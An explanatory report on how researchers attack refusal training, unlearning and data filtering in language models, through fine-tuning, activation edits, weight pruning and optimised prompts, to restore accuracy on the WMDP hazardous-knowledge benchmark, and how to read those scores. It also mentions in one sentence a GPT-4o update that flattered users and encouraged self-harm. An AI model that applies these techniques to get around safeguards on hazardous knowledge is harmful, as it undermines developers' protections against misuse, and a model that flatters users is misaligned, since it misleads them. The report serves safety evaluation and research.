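# Attacks That Restore a Language Model's Accuracy on Restricted-Knowledge Questions, and What the Scores Show

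## How models are kept from answering, and what it means to restore an answer

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents and can then answer questions in ordinary language. Because those documents include scientific papers, textbooks and program code, the model picks up some knowledge that would help a person break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Developers try to keep models from giving out this restricted knowledge. Researchers test the safeguards by attacking them, which here means trying to get the correct answers back, and mostly report the results as accuracy on multiple-choice questions. An attack might raise a protected model's accuracy from 30% to 60%. The meaning of such a rise depends a good deal on why the model was failing before the attack.

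### Three reasons for a missing answer

Suppose a fictional bakery, Hallam's, puts cardamom in its ginger biscuits, and a developer wants to stop its model from revealing this. The test is a multiple-choice question about which of four spices Hallam's uses.

The developer can train the model to decline. After this refusal training, the model replies that it cannot help with questions about Hallam's, but it still stores the link between Hallam's and cardamom. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) calls refusal training the primary safeguard against malicious use and notes that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to answer anyway, can defeat it. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a comparatively small set of examples, can also defeat it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the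 safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself. The developer trains the finished model further, so that it guesses or produces nonsense about Hallam's but still answers questions about shortbread. Li and colleagues introduced one such method, RMU. On text about the restricted topic, its forget loss pushes the model's activations (the numbers the network computes between question and answer) towards a random direction and makes them very large, which disrupts the rest of the computation. On ordinary text, its retain loss penalises any drift from the original model's activations. Training minimises forget loss + α × retain loss, and the developer sets α according to how much the rest of the model's knowledge matters.

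Researchers disagree about whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. The Center for AI Safety's launch announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, said that unlearning methods "remove hazardous knowledge from the model altogether". But Li and colleagues themselves found that fine-tuning restored the scores, and later attacks have mostly supported that finding, so it is safer to call the knowledge hidden than removed.

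Data filtering starts earlier. The developer deletes every document about Hallam's before training, so the model never learns about the cardamom. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering for biological threats, the researchers flagged documents containing two or more terms from a blocklist, then passed them to a small classifier. Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83% of the computation used in training. The filter also removed many harmless documents, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). Most leading laboratories do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). However, a model that never learned the recipe can still repeat it if somebody pastes the page from the recipe book into the prompt, and Casper and colleagues report that this works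 with biological topics as well.

None of these safeguards affects only hazardous knowledge. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) reports that hazardous knowledge shares vocabulary, concepts and causal structure with related harmless expertise, and that refusal training and unlearning both affect the harmless material too.

"Restoring" an answer means something different for each model. With the refusing model, the attack removes the tendency to decline and adds no knowledge. The filtered model has no answer to restore, so if it picks cardamom after fine-tuning, it either learned this from the attacker's examples or inferred it from other knowledge about baking. The unlearned model could resemble either of these cases, and it takes careful experiments to tell which. The difference matters in practice because an attacker who must teach the model a fact needs to have the fact already,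 or at least many documents that contain it.

### What the attacker can reach

Developers also differ in how much access they give other people to a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists seven levels, from fully closed to fully open. Three situations cover most of what matters for recovery attacks.

Many users can only send prompts, through a chatbot or a programming interface. An attacker with this access is mostly limited to jailbreaks, and the developer's safeguards in and around the model remain in place. The developer can also screen questions and replies, monitor accounts, cut off a user or withdraw the model. As an example of withdrawal, Casper and colleagues cite GPT-4o in April 2025, when OpenAI went back to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update flattered users and encouraged self-harm.

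Some companies also sell a fine-tuning service, in which the customer uploads examples and the company trains a copy of the model on them and runs it on its own machines. The customer never sees the weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model, but does get to change them. Zhan and colleagues, cited in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, removed a closed model's refusals this way. The company can keep its outside filters and monitoring on and can inspect the uploaded examples, although Casper and colleagues count detecting disguised ones among the unsolved problems. Li and colleagues suggest that the company also apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning, just before it puts the model into service, so that an attacker cannot fine-tune the model after the unlearning.

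Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filter, which is a separate program. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes such safeguards as trivial to disable. Once the weights are public, the developer also can no longer control access, monitor use or roll back the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, observes that many existing safety procedures assume the developer can do all three.

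The remaining safeguards are those the developer put into the weights, namely trained refusals, unlearning, and the gaps in knowledge left by filtering. The attacker can work on all of these in private, by fine-tuning the model or altering its internals directly. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, so a developer can only hope to make the attack laborious. How laborious it is depends on the safeguard and the size of the model. According to the summary in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026), attackers can currently undo unlearning rapidly, while filtering is more resistant. Tse and colleagues point out that the largest open models need substantial computing and expertise to run and fine-tune, which for now concentrates this risk among well-resourced actors.

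A result obtained at one level of access may therefore not hold at another. A fine-tuning attack on downloaded weights is weak evidence about a chatbot whose users can only type prompts. A model that resists prompt attacks may still be easy to alter, so the *Singapore Consensus* recommends that worst-case assessments of open-weight models test them under malicious fine-tuning.

### WMDP, MMLU and selective gains

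Many experiments on unlearning and filtering use the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, released it in March 2024 with the data company Scale AI and a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, consultants and industry partners. Li and colleagues say they created it because the tests that governments and laboratories already used for dangerous capabilities were private and each covered a few narrow routes to harm. They also say that researchers who wanted to develop unlearning had no public benchmark for it.

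The first version had 4,157 questions. The current one has 3,668: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. According to the project's notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, questions were cut in April 2024 because some on cybersecurity were too long to run conveniently and some on biology had too little potential for misuse. Scores from the first weeks are therefore not exactly comparable with later ones.

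The questions are proxies because publishing hazardous questions and answers would be a hazard. The question writers first modelled how an attack might proceed, then asked about knowledge that is "a precursor, neighbor, or component" of the dangerous part. For Hallam's biscuits, a neighbour might be a question about a rival bakery's published recipe, and a component might be the right oven temperature. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two more experts checked the biology and chemistry questions specifically for sensitive content, and lawyers reviewed the whole set against American export controls.

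During this screening, the team removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, then used them to check whether the public questions were a good proxy. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the public questions track more hazardous knowledge, though it comes from two models in one field, and the private questions were also multiple-choice.

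Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. In the standard procedure, the testing software takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model assigns the highest probability, and the model writes no reply. A model that would refuse in conversation therefore still receives a score, and refusal training has little effect on that score. Refusals were rare even where they could be counted. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) records them on 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and none for the other models it compares. gpt-oss-120b scored 86.3% on biology, so the knowledge that WMDP tests is common in recent open models.

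An attack that raises a model's WMDP score may have affected the model more generally, so researchers need a control. They usually use MMLU, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled from 15,908 freely available questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Like WMDP, it has four options per question. Li and colleagues used it to measure how much unlearning reduced general performance. RMU lowered the score of a small model, Zephyr-7B, from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP biology but only from 58.1% to 57.1% on MMLU. LLMU, an older method, lowered the same model's MMLU score to 44.7% and its biology score only to 59.5%.

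A gain is selective if accuracy on restricted questions rises by clearly more than chance variation would produce, while accuracy on unrelated questions stays about the same or falls. After RMU, the Zephyr model scores about 31% on the restricted questions and 57% on the unrelated ones. An attack that raised the first score to 60% and left the second at 57% would produce a selective gain. An attack that raised the scores to 45% and 70% would not, and the most likely explanation would be that the attack's training had made the model better at multiple-choice tests in general.

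MMLU partly overlaps with WMDP, since its 57 subjects include virology and computer security. RMU cut Zephyr's virology score from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would give, so an attack that reversed RMU should raise that score too. A careful control therefore excludes virology. A selective gain also does not show that the model already had the knowledge. Fine-tuning a filtered model on documents about Hallam's would produce a perfectly selective gain by teaching it new information.

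### Four steps from a score to harm

Even a clean, selective gain is some distance from anybody getting hurt. Four things have to happen, and evidence for one is not evidence for the next:

1. The attack restores correct choices. The model picks cardamom from the four spices more often than it did before.
2. The model can also explain the answer in its own words. With no options in front of it, it names the spice and describes how the baker uses it.
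3. The explanation helps with a real task. Somebody who followed it would get the right biscuit, which requires the quantities and the order of work to be right as well.
4. A person completes the task with that help, in an actual kitchen, with whatever skill and equipment they have.

A WMDP score is direct evidence about only the first step. When they released the test, Li and colleagues said that a low score means a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a high score does not necessarily mean the model is unsafe, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the chemistry questions, likewise notes that they do not assess whether a model would give hazardous assistance in an interactive setting.

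In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3, then the leading model, could recite the rule for the order of operations in arithmetic but still completed (1 + 1) × 2 with 3. Current models do not make that mistake, but recalling a rule and applying it are still separate abilities to test.

A model can also fail an earlier step and still pass a later one. The filtered model would fail the first step when tested without the recipe page, but it might do quite well on the third with the page in its prompt.

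The last step draws the most disagreement. A common objection to knowledge tests in biology is that people are limited mainly by materials and equipment, so a better-informed model changes little. Li and colleagues reply that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease those limits, that some kinds of knowledge help a person get around them, and that knowledge of more dangerous threats raises the expected damage even if the limits remain. These are reasons to keep measuring knowledge, but only trials with people can measure how much a given rise in accuracy adds to what a person can do.

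## What multiple-choice accuracy measures, and where it misleads

*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) measures accuracy on WMDP in the standard way, as the share of questions where the model assigns the correct letter the highest probability. Researchers usually take a low score after unlearning to mean that the model can no longer recall the material, and a rise after an attack to mean that it can again. Both inferences are often right, but several other factors affect the score.

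### An answer to every question

This method is called forced-choice scoring because the software records an answer even for a model that would refuse. Suppose cardamom is option B in the question about Hallam's biscuits, and the model has had refusal training. It puts 95% of its probability on a reply beginning with "I", as in "I can't help with that", 2% on "B", and less than 1% on each of the other letters. The software compares only the four letters, so it records a correct answer. A model badly damaged by unlearning might put almost all its probability on nonsense, but the software still records whichever letter is slightly more probable than the other three, and that letter is correct about a quarter of the time.

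Small choices in the software can change the result. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, add together the model's scores for "a", "A" and other versions of the same letter before comparing options, because this changed the top answer in many cases.

The recorded letter can also differ from the answer a user would read. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for six chat models on MMLU. For the smallest Llama 2 model, they differed on 51.4% of questions. Its written answers were 41.0% accurate and its recorded letters 34.9%, so forced choice understated its knowledge. For Mixtral 8x7B, the most accurate of the six, the two differed on 9.0% of questions, and their accuracies were within half a percentage point of each other. These models are old, and the disagreement shrank as the Llama 2 models got larger, so the problem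 is probably smaller for current chat models.

Accuracy is harder to interpret for unlearned models. *Leak@k* (2025) describes a version of WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, with a fifth option for saying "I don't know". The original model chose this option for 12.4% of the questions, a version treated with RMU for 62.5%, and a version treated with NPO for 94.2%. NPO trains the model to treat text on the restricted topic as a response to avoid. The ordinary test has no such option, so the models have to choose one of four letters on these questions too. The "I don't know" rates do not settle whether the knowledge is gone, since a model could learn to prefer that option while still storing the answer.

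Two models can also reach nearly the same score in different ways. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, applied twelve unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. When answers were scored by letter, the RMU version got 27% on WMDP and the NPO version 28%. The team then had the models write out their answers, and a separate language model judged that 70% of the original model's replies implied the correct answer, compared with 16% of RMU's and 2% of NPO's. NPO had lowered the model's scores for all four answer letters to about the same level, and in the team's example the model kept repeating one fragment of text. RMU had left the let
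s' scores closer to the original's but changed their order. The damage from NPO also showed on MMLU, the general test, where it scored 46% against RMU's 60%.

*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), however, finds a strong correlation between accuracy measured from the letter a model writes and accuracy measured from its probabilities, across eight unlearning methods and three model families. So odd answer formatting generally isn't hiding what unlearned models know. But this comparison is narrower than Fan and colleagues', because it checks whether the model's next token is one of the four letters, and a model can write the right letter without being able to explain the answer. If the model writes anything else, it scores 25%, the same as guessing, so a model that knows the answer but phrases it differently looks like one that doesn't know it.

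### Chance, error and the size of the gap

A guessing model seldom scores exactly 25%. If we treat the 1,273 biology questions as a sample of the questions experts might have written, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. At 50% accuracy, the margin is about 2.7 points either way. For the 408 chemistry questions it is 4.9 points, so a rise from 50% to 53% is weak evidence of a real improvement. When a model takes the same questions before and after an attack, the margin of error on the change depends on how many answers switched, and it can be much smaller. These margins don't include variation between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating the run.

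Because models start from different levels, researchers often convert a rise into the share of the gap recovered:

share = (accuracy after the attack − accuracy after unlearning) / (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

In 2026, a researcher on a short AI safety training programme attacked six existing unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in several ways and posted the results on an online forum. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP-Bio, and the version unlearned with RMU scored 28.0%. An attack that altered the RMU version's internal activations raised its score to 53.9%, regaining 25.9 of the 45.2 points that unlearning had removed, or 57%.

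Correcting for lucky guesses does not change this figure. If a model answers a share k of the questions correctly without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. Under this assumption, k is 64.3% for the original model, 4.0% for the unlearned model and 38.5% for the attacked model, so the attack still recovers 57% of the difference between the original and unlearned models.

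The share is much less reliable when the gap is small. If a weak model scored 35% originally and 28% after unlearning, a sampling error of 2.5 points would be more than a third of the gap. The formula also assumes that the attack would not have raised the original model's score, which is sometimes false. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, built an optimised prompt that could carry information from the test itself. It raised a small model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%, even though that model had never undergone unlearning. A researcher who tried such a prompt only on an unlearned model would count the whole rise as recovered knowledge, so the same attack should also be run on the original model as a control.

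### Selective gains, and what the models wrote

The researcher on the small project also fine-tuned all six versions on material unrelated to biology, so the training is unlikely to have taught them the answers. The six versions used RMU, NPO, ILU variants of both, IDK-AP, which trains a model to reply that it does not know, and GradDiff, which makes the model worse at predicting restricted text while continuing to train it on ordinary text. The accuracies, in per cent, were as follows.

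| Unlearning method | WMDP-Bio before | WMDP-Bio after | MMLU before | MMLU after | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1 | 69.5 | 62.5 | 59.2 | 92 |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0 | 57.8 | 65.3 | 59.4 | 61 |
| NPO | 26.8 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 52.8 | 48 |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 57.1 | 37 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2 | 40.4 | 47.3 | 41.1 | 14 |
| GradDiff | 26.4 | 54.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 | 59 |

The RMU version's gain was clearly selective, since its biology score rose by 41.4 points while its MMLU score fell by 3.3.

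The GradDiff version recovered 59% of the gap, about as much as ILU-RMU, but its MMLU score rose by 29.8 points while its biology score rose by 27.7. It had started at chance on both tests, which means that unlearning had broken the model in general. *RA²* (2026) likewise reports that GradDiff models produced empty, very short or highly repetitive text throughout its tests. Fine-tuning seems to have restored the model's general abilities, including its ability to answer biology questions. This still suggests the biology knowledge was in the weights, because the fine-tuning material contained no biology. It is little evidence of whether an attacker could undo suppression aimed at one topic, because GradDiff had damaged the whole model here.

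The researcher also read what some of the models wrote after the attack on their internal activations. On this evidence, less than half of the apparent recovery came with reasoning that supported the answer. For the RMU version, the explanation supported the newly correct choice in 40% of the cases inspected, did not support it in 23%, and contradicted it or was incoherent in 37%. For ILU-RMU, the figures were 47%, 10% and 43%.

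These percentages look less bad beside those for the control group, the questions that the same versions had answered correctly all along. There, the explanation supported the answer in 63% of cases for RMU and 60% for ILU-RMU, so RMU's 40% should be compared with 63% rather than 100%. The contradictory or incoherent share in the control group was 37% for RMU and 30% for ILU-RMU, while the original Llama model wrote contradictory answers only about 6.7% of the time. Much of the bad reasoning therefore came from damage that unlearning had done and the attack had not repaired.

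The samples were small. Every percentage is consistent with 30 answers per group, and if that is right, the difference between 40% and 63% is near the limit of what chance alone could produce. The researcher saw a similar pattern in answers written after the fine-tuning, but that check was even smaller, and the person judging the answers knew which model had written them. It would be unwise to use the 40–47% to adjust other models' scores downward. The NPO version illustrates the problem more reliably because it does not depend on fine judgements. The attack on its activations recovered 64% of its gap, more than for any other version, yet the model wrote incoherent text whatever the input.

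### Guessing from the options

Someone who knows no biology can score much higher on WMDP-Bio than the 25% expected from random guessing. *Deep Ignorance* found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Question writers tend to qualify the true answer carefully and keep the false ones short, and a language model can learn this pattern from other tests.

This shortcut can inflate the share of the gap recovered. In the worked example, a model that went from 28.0% to 46% by choosing the longest option would have "recovered" 40% of the gap without using any knowledge of biology. An unlearned model at 28.0% makes little use of the shortcut, presumably because unlearning disrupts everything it does with biological text, including comparing answer lengths. An attack that restored only this ability would raise the biology score and leave MMLU unchanged. The gain would look selective, so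 the usual control would not detect the problem.

*Deep Ignorance* tested how far shortcuts can raise scores by giving three larger models the four options without the question. The models scored 54.7%, 51.4% and 50.1%. One had a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before the release of WMDP, so it is unlikely to have memorised the answers from the published test. All three models were right on 405 of the questions, compared with about 20 expected from independent guessing. After the attack on its activations, the RMU version scored 53.9%, which is within the range these models reached without seeing the questions. Its 69.5% after fine-tuning is well above that range and much harder to explain by shortcuts.

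The team first tried to fix this by dropping those 405 questions, leaving 868. In their filtering experiment, a model trained on unfiltered data scored 73.3% on the dropped questions and 43.2% on the rest. Even a model trained on filtered data scored 56.8% on the dropped questions and 33.9% on the rest.

Some of the 405 excluded questions were probably not strictly shortcut questions. A model that knows virology may recognise which of four statements about viruses is true without seeing the question, so the smaller set leaves out some questions that test real knowledge along with those that can be guessed. Its margin of error is also slightly larger, about 3.3 points at 50% accuracy. Both drawbacks are acceptable for testing an attack.

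A test about invented authors had a similar problem. Researchers use it to study unlearning because no model can have read about the authors elsewhere. Easley and Farquhar found that a model with no training on the authors still scored more than 63%. One question described a novelist as Chilean, for example, and only one of the six options was consistent with that. They removed such questions before using the test.

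The second remedy hides the options from the model. The software gives it the question alone and works out how probable each of the four answers would be as a continuation. A long answer is less probable than a short one simply because it contains more words, so the software divides by length:

score(a) = (1/|a|) × log P(a | q)

Here q is the question, a is one of the answers and |a| is its length. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. For Hallam's biscuits, the software would compare the probability of "cardamom" after the question with that of "cinnamon" and the other two, without ever showing the model the four answers together. *Deep Ignorance* excluded 197 questions that make no sense without the options, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer, and kept 1,076.

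This version is harder, and the model can't use any shortcut that depends on comparing options. But it is biased toward common answers. A model may know that Hallam's uses cardamom and still give "cinnamon" a higher probability, because cinnamon is much more common in biscuits. A low score on this version is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks the knowledge than a high score is that it has it.

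Whether an attack seems to work can depend on how the answers are scored. Feng and colleagues tested an optimised prompt on an unlearned model and measured 53.9% accuracy on WMDP-Bio when they scored the answer letter, but only 26.3% when they checked the answers the model wrote. They saw a similar gap after fine-tuning, particularly for NPO models, when they scored answer texts instead of letters. They attribute this to some attacks improving performance on the multiple-choice format more than they restore knowledge. The 53.9% therefore can't be treated as the rate at which this attack would give a user correct answers. The lower score does not prove that the knowledge was missing, however, since a prompt optimised for one format may work badly in another.

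Practice with the multiple-choice format seems to matter less, at least for models that have already had some. *Deep Ignorance* trained two of its finished models on nearly 99,000 more multiple-choice documents, after removing any that contained terms from its biology blocklist. Scores on the 868-question set rose by about two points in both the filtered and the unfiltered model. Both had already seen a great many multiple-choice questions, so a model that had seen few might gain more.

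### Harmless questions in the hazardous set

The formula for the gap measures how far a score has fallen, but a fall to 25% is the ideal result of unlearning only if every question tests something a developer wants to remove. Easley and Farquhar checked a sample of 128 questions from the cybersecurity part of WMDP and judged that 20 of them did not test dangerous knowledge. One was about the command that changes a file's permissions and another was about compressing files, topics that any introductory computing course covers.

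A model that had lost only the dangerous knowledge would still get many of these right. Easley and Farquhar's model scored 58% before unlearning. If it then guessed on the 108 dangerous questions and kept its 58% on the 20 harmless ones, the expected score would be

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20)/128 ≈ 30%

They consider this conservative, because the harmless questions are mostly easy. If the model got all 20 right and guessed on the other 108, it would score (0.25 × 108 + 20)/128, or about 37%. A score of 25% on this part of the benchmark would then be a sign that unlearning had gone too far and also removed ordinary computing knowledge.

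The size of the correction is uncertain. Of the 128 questions sampled, 20 were judged harmless, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 22%, which puts the upper figure between about 32% and 41%. Easley and Farquhar also had an interest in the answer, since their own unlearning method left the model at 37%, the top of their range. Another team might draw the line between harmless and dangerous elsewhere. Still, file compression is hard to call an offensive skill, so some correction is clearly needed.

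For recovery attacks, this means that part of the accuracy gap may consist of harmless knowledge. If unlearning lowers a model's accuracy from 58% to 25% and an attack raises it to 35%, the attack has recovered 30% of the gap, but it may have restored only basic computing knowledge. A breakdown by question would show whether it did, and producing one takes almost no work once somebody has labelled the questions.

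### What the format does well

Most of these problems can be remedied, and there are good reasons to use multiple choice. Forced-choice scoring takes little compute because, as Easley and Farquhar point out, the model processes each question only once, whereas a written answer takes a separate computation for each word or part of a word. A team can therefore test a model repeatedly during a long fine-tuning attack and see when the score begins to rise. The method also works on models that haven't been trained for conversation, so it suited the *Deep Ignorance* models. Scoring is automatic, which is why Li and colleagues chose the format.

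Multiple-choice accuracy is also easy to reproduce. Two laboratories that run the same model through the same software on the same questions should get nearly the same score. Written answers need a judge, and the score depends on the judge. Fan and colleagues had three models judge the original Llama model's answers, and the resulting scores were 70%, 72% and 62%. The judges broadly agreed about which unlearning methods left the most knowledge, so written answers are usable evidence. But a difference of a few points between two papers may come from the judges alone.

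Multiple-choice scoring can ignore refusals, which makes it a poor guide to what a chatbot's users will see but a better way to measure what the model has stored. Wang and colleagues found that the smallest Llama 2 chat model refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios. It therefore failed the whole subject when graded on its written answers, although its letter probabilities still produced a score. Training a model to refuse biology questions would hide its knowledge from a written test in the same way. In the 2026 project on Llama-3-8B, the researcher disabled refusals in the ILU-RMU version, and the refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98% to 0%. The WMDP-Bio score did not measurably change, and the margin of error excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points, so refusals did not explain that model's low biology score.

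## Experiments on models whose knowledge was suppressed after training

Most recovery experiments start with a fully trained model whose knowledge of one topic researchers have then suppressed. Nearly all of them include the suppression method RMU, so it helps to know how RMU works before looking at how it fails.

### What RMU changes in the model

RMU disturbs the model's activations on restricted text partway through the computation. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, write its forget loss as

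forget loss = average over restricted texts of Σₜ ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

Here h(t) stands for the activations at token t (a word or part of a word), u is a randomly chosen direction, and c sets the size of the target. The loss reaches zero when every token of restricted text produces the same vector, c·u. The later stages then receive nothing that distinguishes a sentence about cardamom from one about cinnamon.

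In refusal training, the developer shows the model pairs of replies and trains it to prefer the one that declines, which can leave the model's internal computation largely unchanged. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) compared this method with RMU by trying to read answers directly from the intermediate activations of Zephyr-7B. Their best readings on WMDP-Bio were 66% correct for the untreated model, 48% for a version with refusal-style training, and 32% for the RMU version. RMU therefore disrupts the computation far more than refusal training does.

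The facts may still be in the weights. RMU adjusts only a small part of the network, and its loss depends only on activations, so the training includes no check that the stored link between Hallam's and cardamom is gone. Deeb and Roger (2024) note in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* that attempts to read answers from the activations of RMU models fail even though jailbreaks can still get answers out of these models. Reading activations is therefore a poor test of whether RMU has removed anything.

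### How to tell hidden knowledge from removed knowledge

Deeb and Roger give an exact definition of removal. Their example is the founding of the World Health Organization, which happened in 1948. Imagine that it had happened in 1949 and that a developer had trained the same model on that history. If unlearning really removes the date, the two models should end up with weights that differ only by the ordinary randomness of training. In symbols,

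I(U(θ), Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the weights after the original training, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a large model, because it would mean training the model many times on altered histories.

To test indirectly whether unlearning removed knowledge or only hid it, researchers fine-tune the unlearned model on material that lacks the answers. If the model then answers correctly, the knowledge must already have been in its weights, so unlearning had only hidden it.

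This argument assumes that the material contains neither the answers nor anything from which the model could infer them. It also assumes that accuracy rises because the model knows the answers, not because it has become better at taking tests or found shortcuts. If accuracy stays low after the attack, that doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because the attack may have been too weak or the model may have become bad at learning anything.

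### Ten examples, four hundred answers

Łucki and colleagues ran an early test of this argument in 2024. Zephyr-7B originally scored 64.4% on WMDP-Bio, while the version treated with RMU scored 29.9% and the version treated with NPO scored 29.5%.

For comparison, the team trained a third version to refuse questions on the same topic, and it scored 27.9%. Ordinary refusal training barely affects a forced-choice score, but here the reply the model learned to avoid in each training pair on the restricted topic was the correct option. The training therefore made the right answer less probable as well as teaching the model to decline, which explains the low score.

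The team then attacked all three versions in several ways. The accuracies on WMDP-Bio, in per cent, were as follows.

| | RMU | NPO | Refusal-style training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After suppression | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |
| Share of gap recovered by that fine-tuning | 92 | 66 | 80 |
| After changes to internal activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
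| After removal of a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| With an optimised prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |

The fine-tuning result satisfies the first premise fairly well. The ten "unrelated" examples were about biology but outside the restricted topic, since they came from the material that unlearning is supposed to preserve. General biology might help a model work out a few answers. But the RMU version gained 31.7 points on 1,273 questions, or about 400 more correct answers, and ten passages can't contain that many answers. With more such examples, all three versions returned to their original accuracy.

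The second premise holds well for RMU and less well for NPO. MMLU scores fell by less than two points during the fine-tuning, so the models had not simply become better at taking tests. Shortcuts are harder to rule out, because the larger models in *Deep Ignorance* scored 50% to 55% when shown only the answer options. The RMU version's 61.6% and the refusal-trained version's 57.0% are above that range, but the NPO version's 52.7% is within it, so some of its recovery could be a restored ability to compare options.

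Few people would claim that refusal training erases knowledge, so the third version, which was trained to refuse, shows roughly what recovery looks like when the knowledge is still there. The RMU version recovered a larger share of its gap than the third version did.

The attack on internal activations supports the same conclusion, because it changes no weights and so can use only what unlearning left in them. It raised the RMU version's accuracy to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's. The last row of the table is weaker evidence, because the team optimised the prompt on a few of the test's own questions.

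NPO held up better than the other two methods under every attack in the table, which Łucki and colleagues take as a sign that it works at a deeper level. The NPO version had also lost six points on MMLU, where RMU had lost one, so some of its resistance could have come from general damage to the model. General damage probably doesn't explain all of it, because the refusal-trained version had lost more than eight points and still recovered more accuracy under attack than the NPO version did.

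The attacked models would have been less useful to a user than their scores suggest. With an optimised prompt, the RMU version could again discuss the restricted questions, but its replies were often wrong and overconfident. The prompts that restored the highest multiple-choice scores did not always restore coherent conversation. Of the steps from a score to harm, the attack clearly achieved the first but only partly achieved the second.

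### Facts that cannot be inferred from one another

A passage on one biology subject might still help a model reconstruct another, because the subjects are connected. To address this, Deeb and Roger collected facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, applied unlearning to all of them, and split them at random into two groups. They then fine-tuned the unlearned model on the first group and tested it on the second.

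Suppose Hallam's were one of a hundred unconnected bakeries. The attacker would train the model on the secret spices of eighty and then ask it about the other twenty. Knowing that one bakery uses nutmeg doesn't help anyone guess what another uses. But if the model had learned to withhold everything about bakeries' spices, training it to answer for eighty might stop it from withholding the rest.

They used four sets of facts. The first pairs twentieth-century events with their years. The second pairs made-up people with random birth years, which the team first had to teach the model and which nobody could infer from anything else. The third divides MMLU into groups of subjects with little in common. The fourth is a reduced version of WMDP, made because several of the original questions rely on the same piece of information and others test skills instead of facts. For this reason, the original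 WMDP tests the first premise less cleanly than these sets do.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B. RMU and gradient difference (GradDiff) both lowered accuracy on the chosen facts. Fine-tuning on one group of these facts then brought accuracy on the other group close to its original level. A third method, which trains the model on random wrong answers, had lowered accuracy less than RMU and GradDiff.

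Developers apply unlearning gently to protect the model's other abilities, which might explain why so much knowledge survives. The team tested this explanation on the historical dates by applying RMU at increasing strengths. Even when RMU was so strong that accuracy on the knowledge it was meant to preserve fell to 25%, the level expected from guessing, fine-tuning still brought back most of the hidden dates.

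The paper's best-known number is 88%, the lowest recovery rate among the methods that preserved other knowledge. It is easy to misread. Deeb and Roger calculate it as

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / accuracy of the original model after the same fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the original model too is a sensible control, since it removes any gain the attack would have produced without unlearning. But the formula does not subtract the accuracy the model kept after unlearning, or the 25% it would get by guessing. If the original model scored 65%, a model that had forgotten everything and guessed would still have a recovery rate of 38%.

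The recovery rate is therefore a share of the original accuracy, and the share of the lost accuracy that was regained is normally lower. Xiao and colleagues later ran the same kind of split on a reduced WMDP-Bio. The original model scored 64.0%, the RMU version 26.7%, and the RMU version after fine-tuning 49.8%. Fine-tuning brought the RMU version to 78% of the original accuracy but regained only 62% of the accuracy lost. The method that trains on wrong answers had suppressed less to begin with, so its recovery rate would have been fairly high without any attack.

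Deeb and Roger averaged accuracy over two held-back groups of 157 questions each, so the margin of error is about 5.5 points at 50% accuracy. That is too wide to rank the methods but much smaller than the accuracy the attacks recovered.

### Recovery without answer options

None of these tests required the model to write its own answer. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) removed the answer options from 70 WMDP questions and had the models write replies. A separate language model then rated each reply from 1 to 10.

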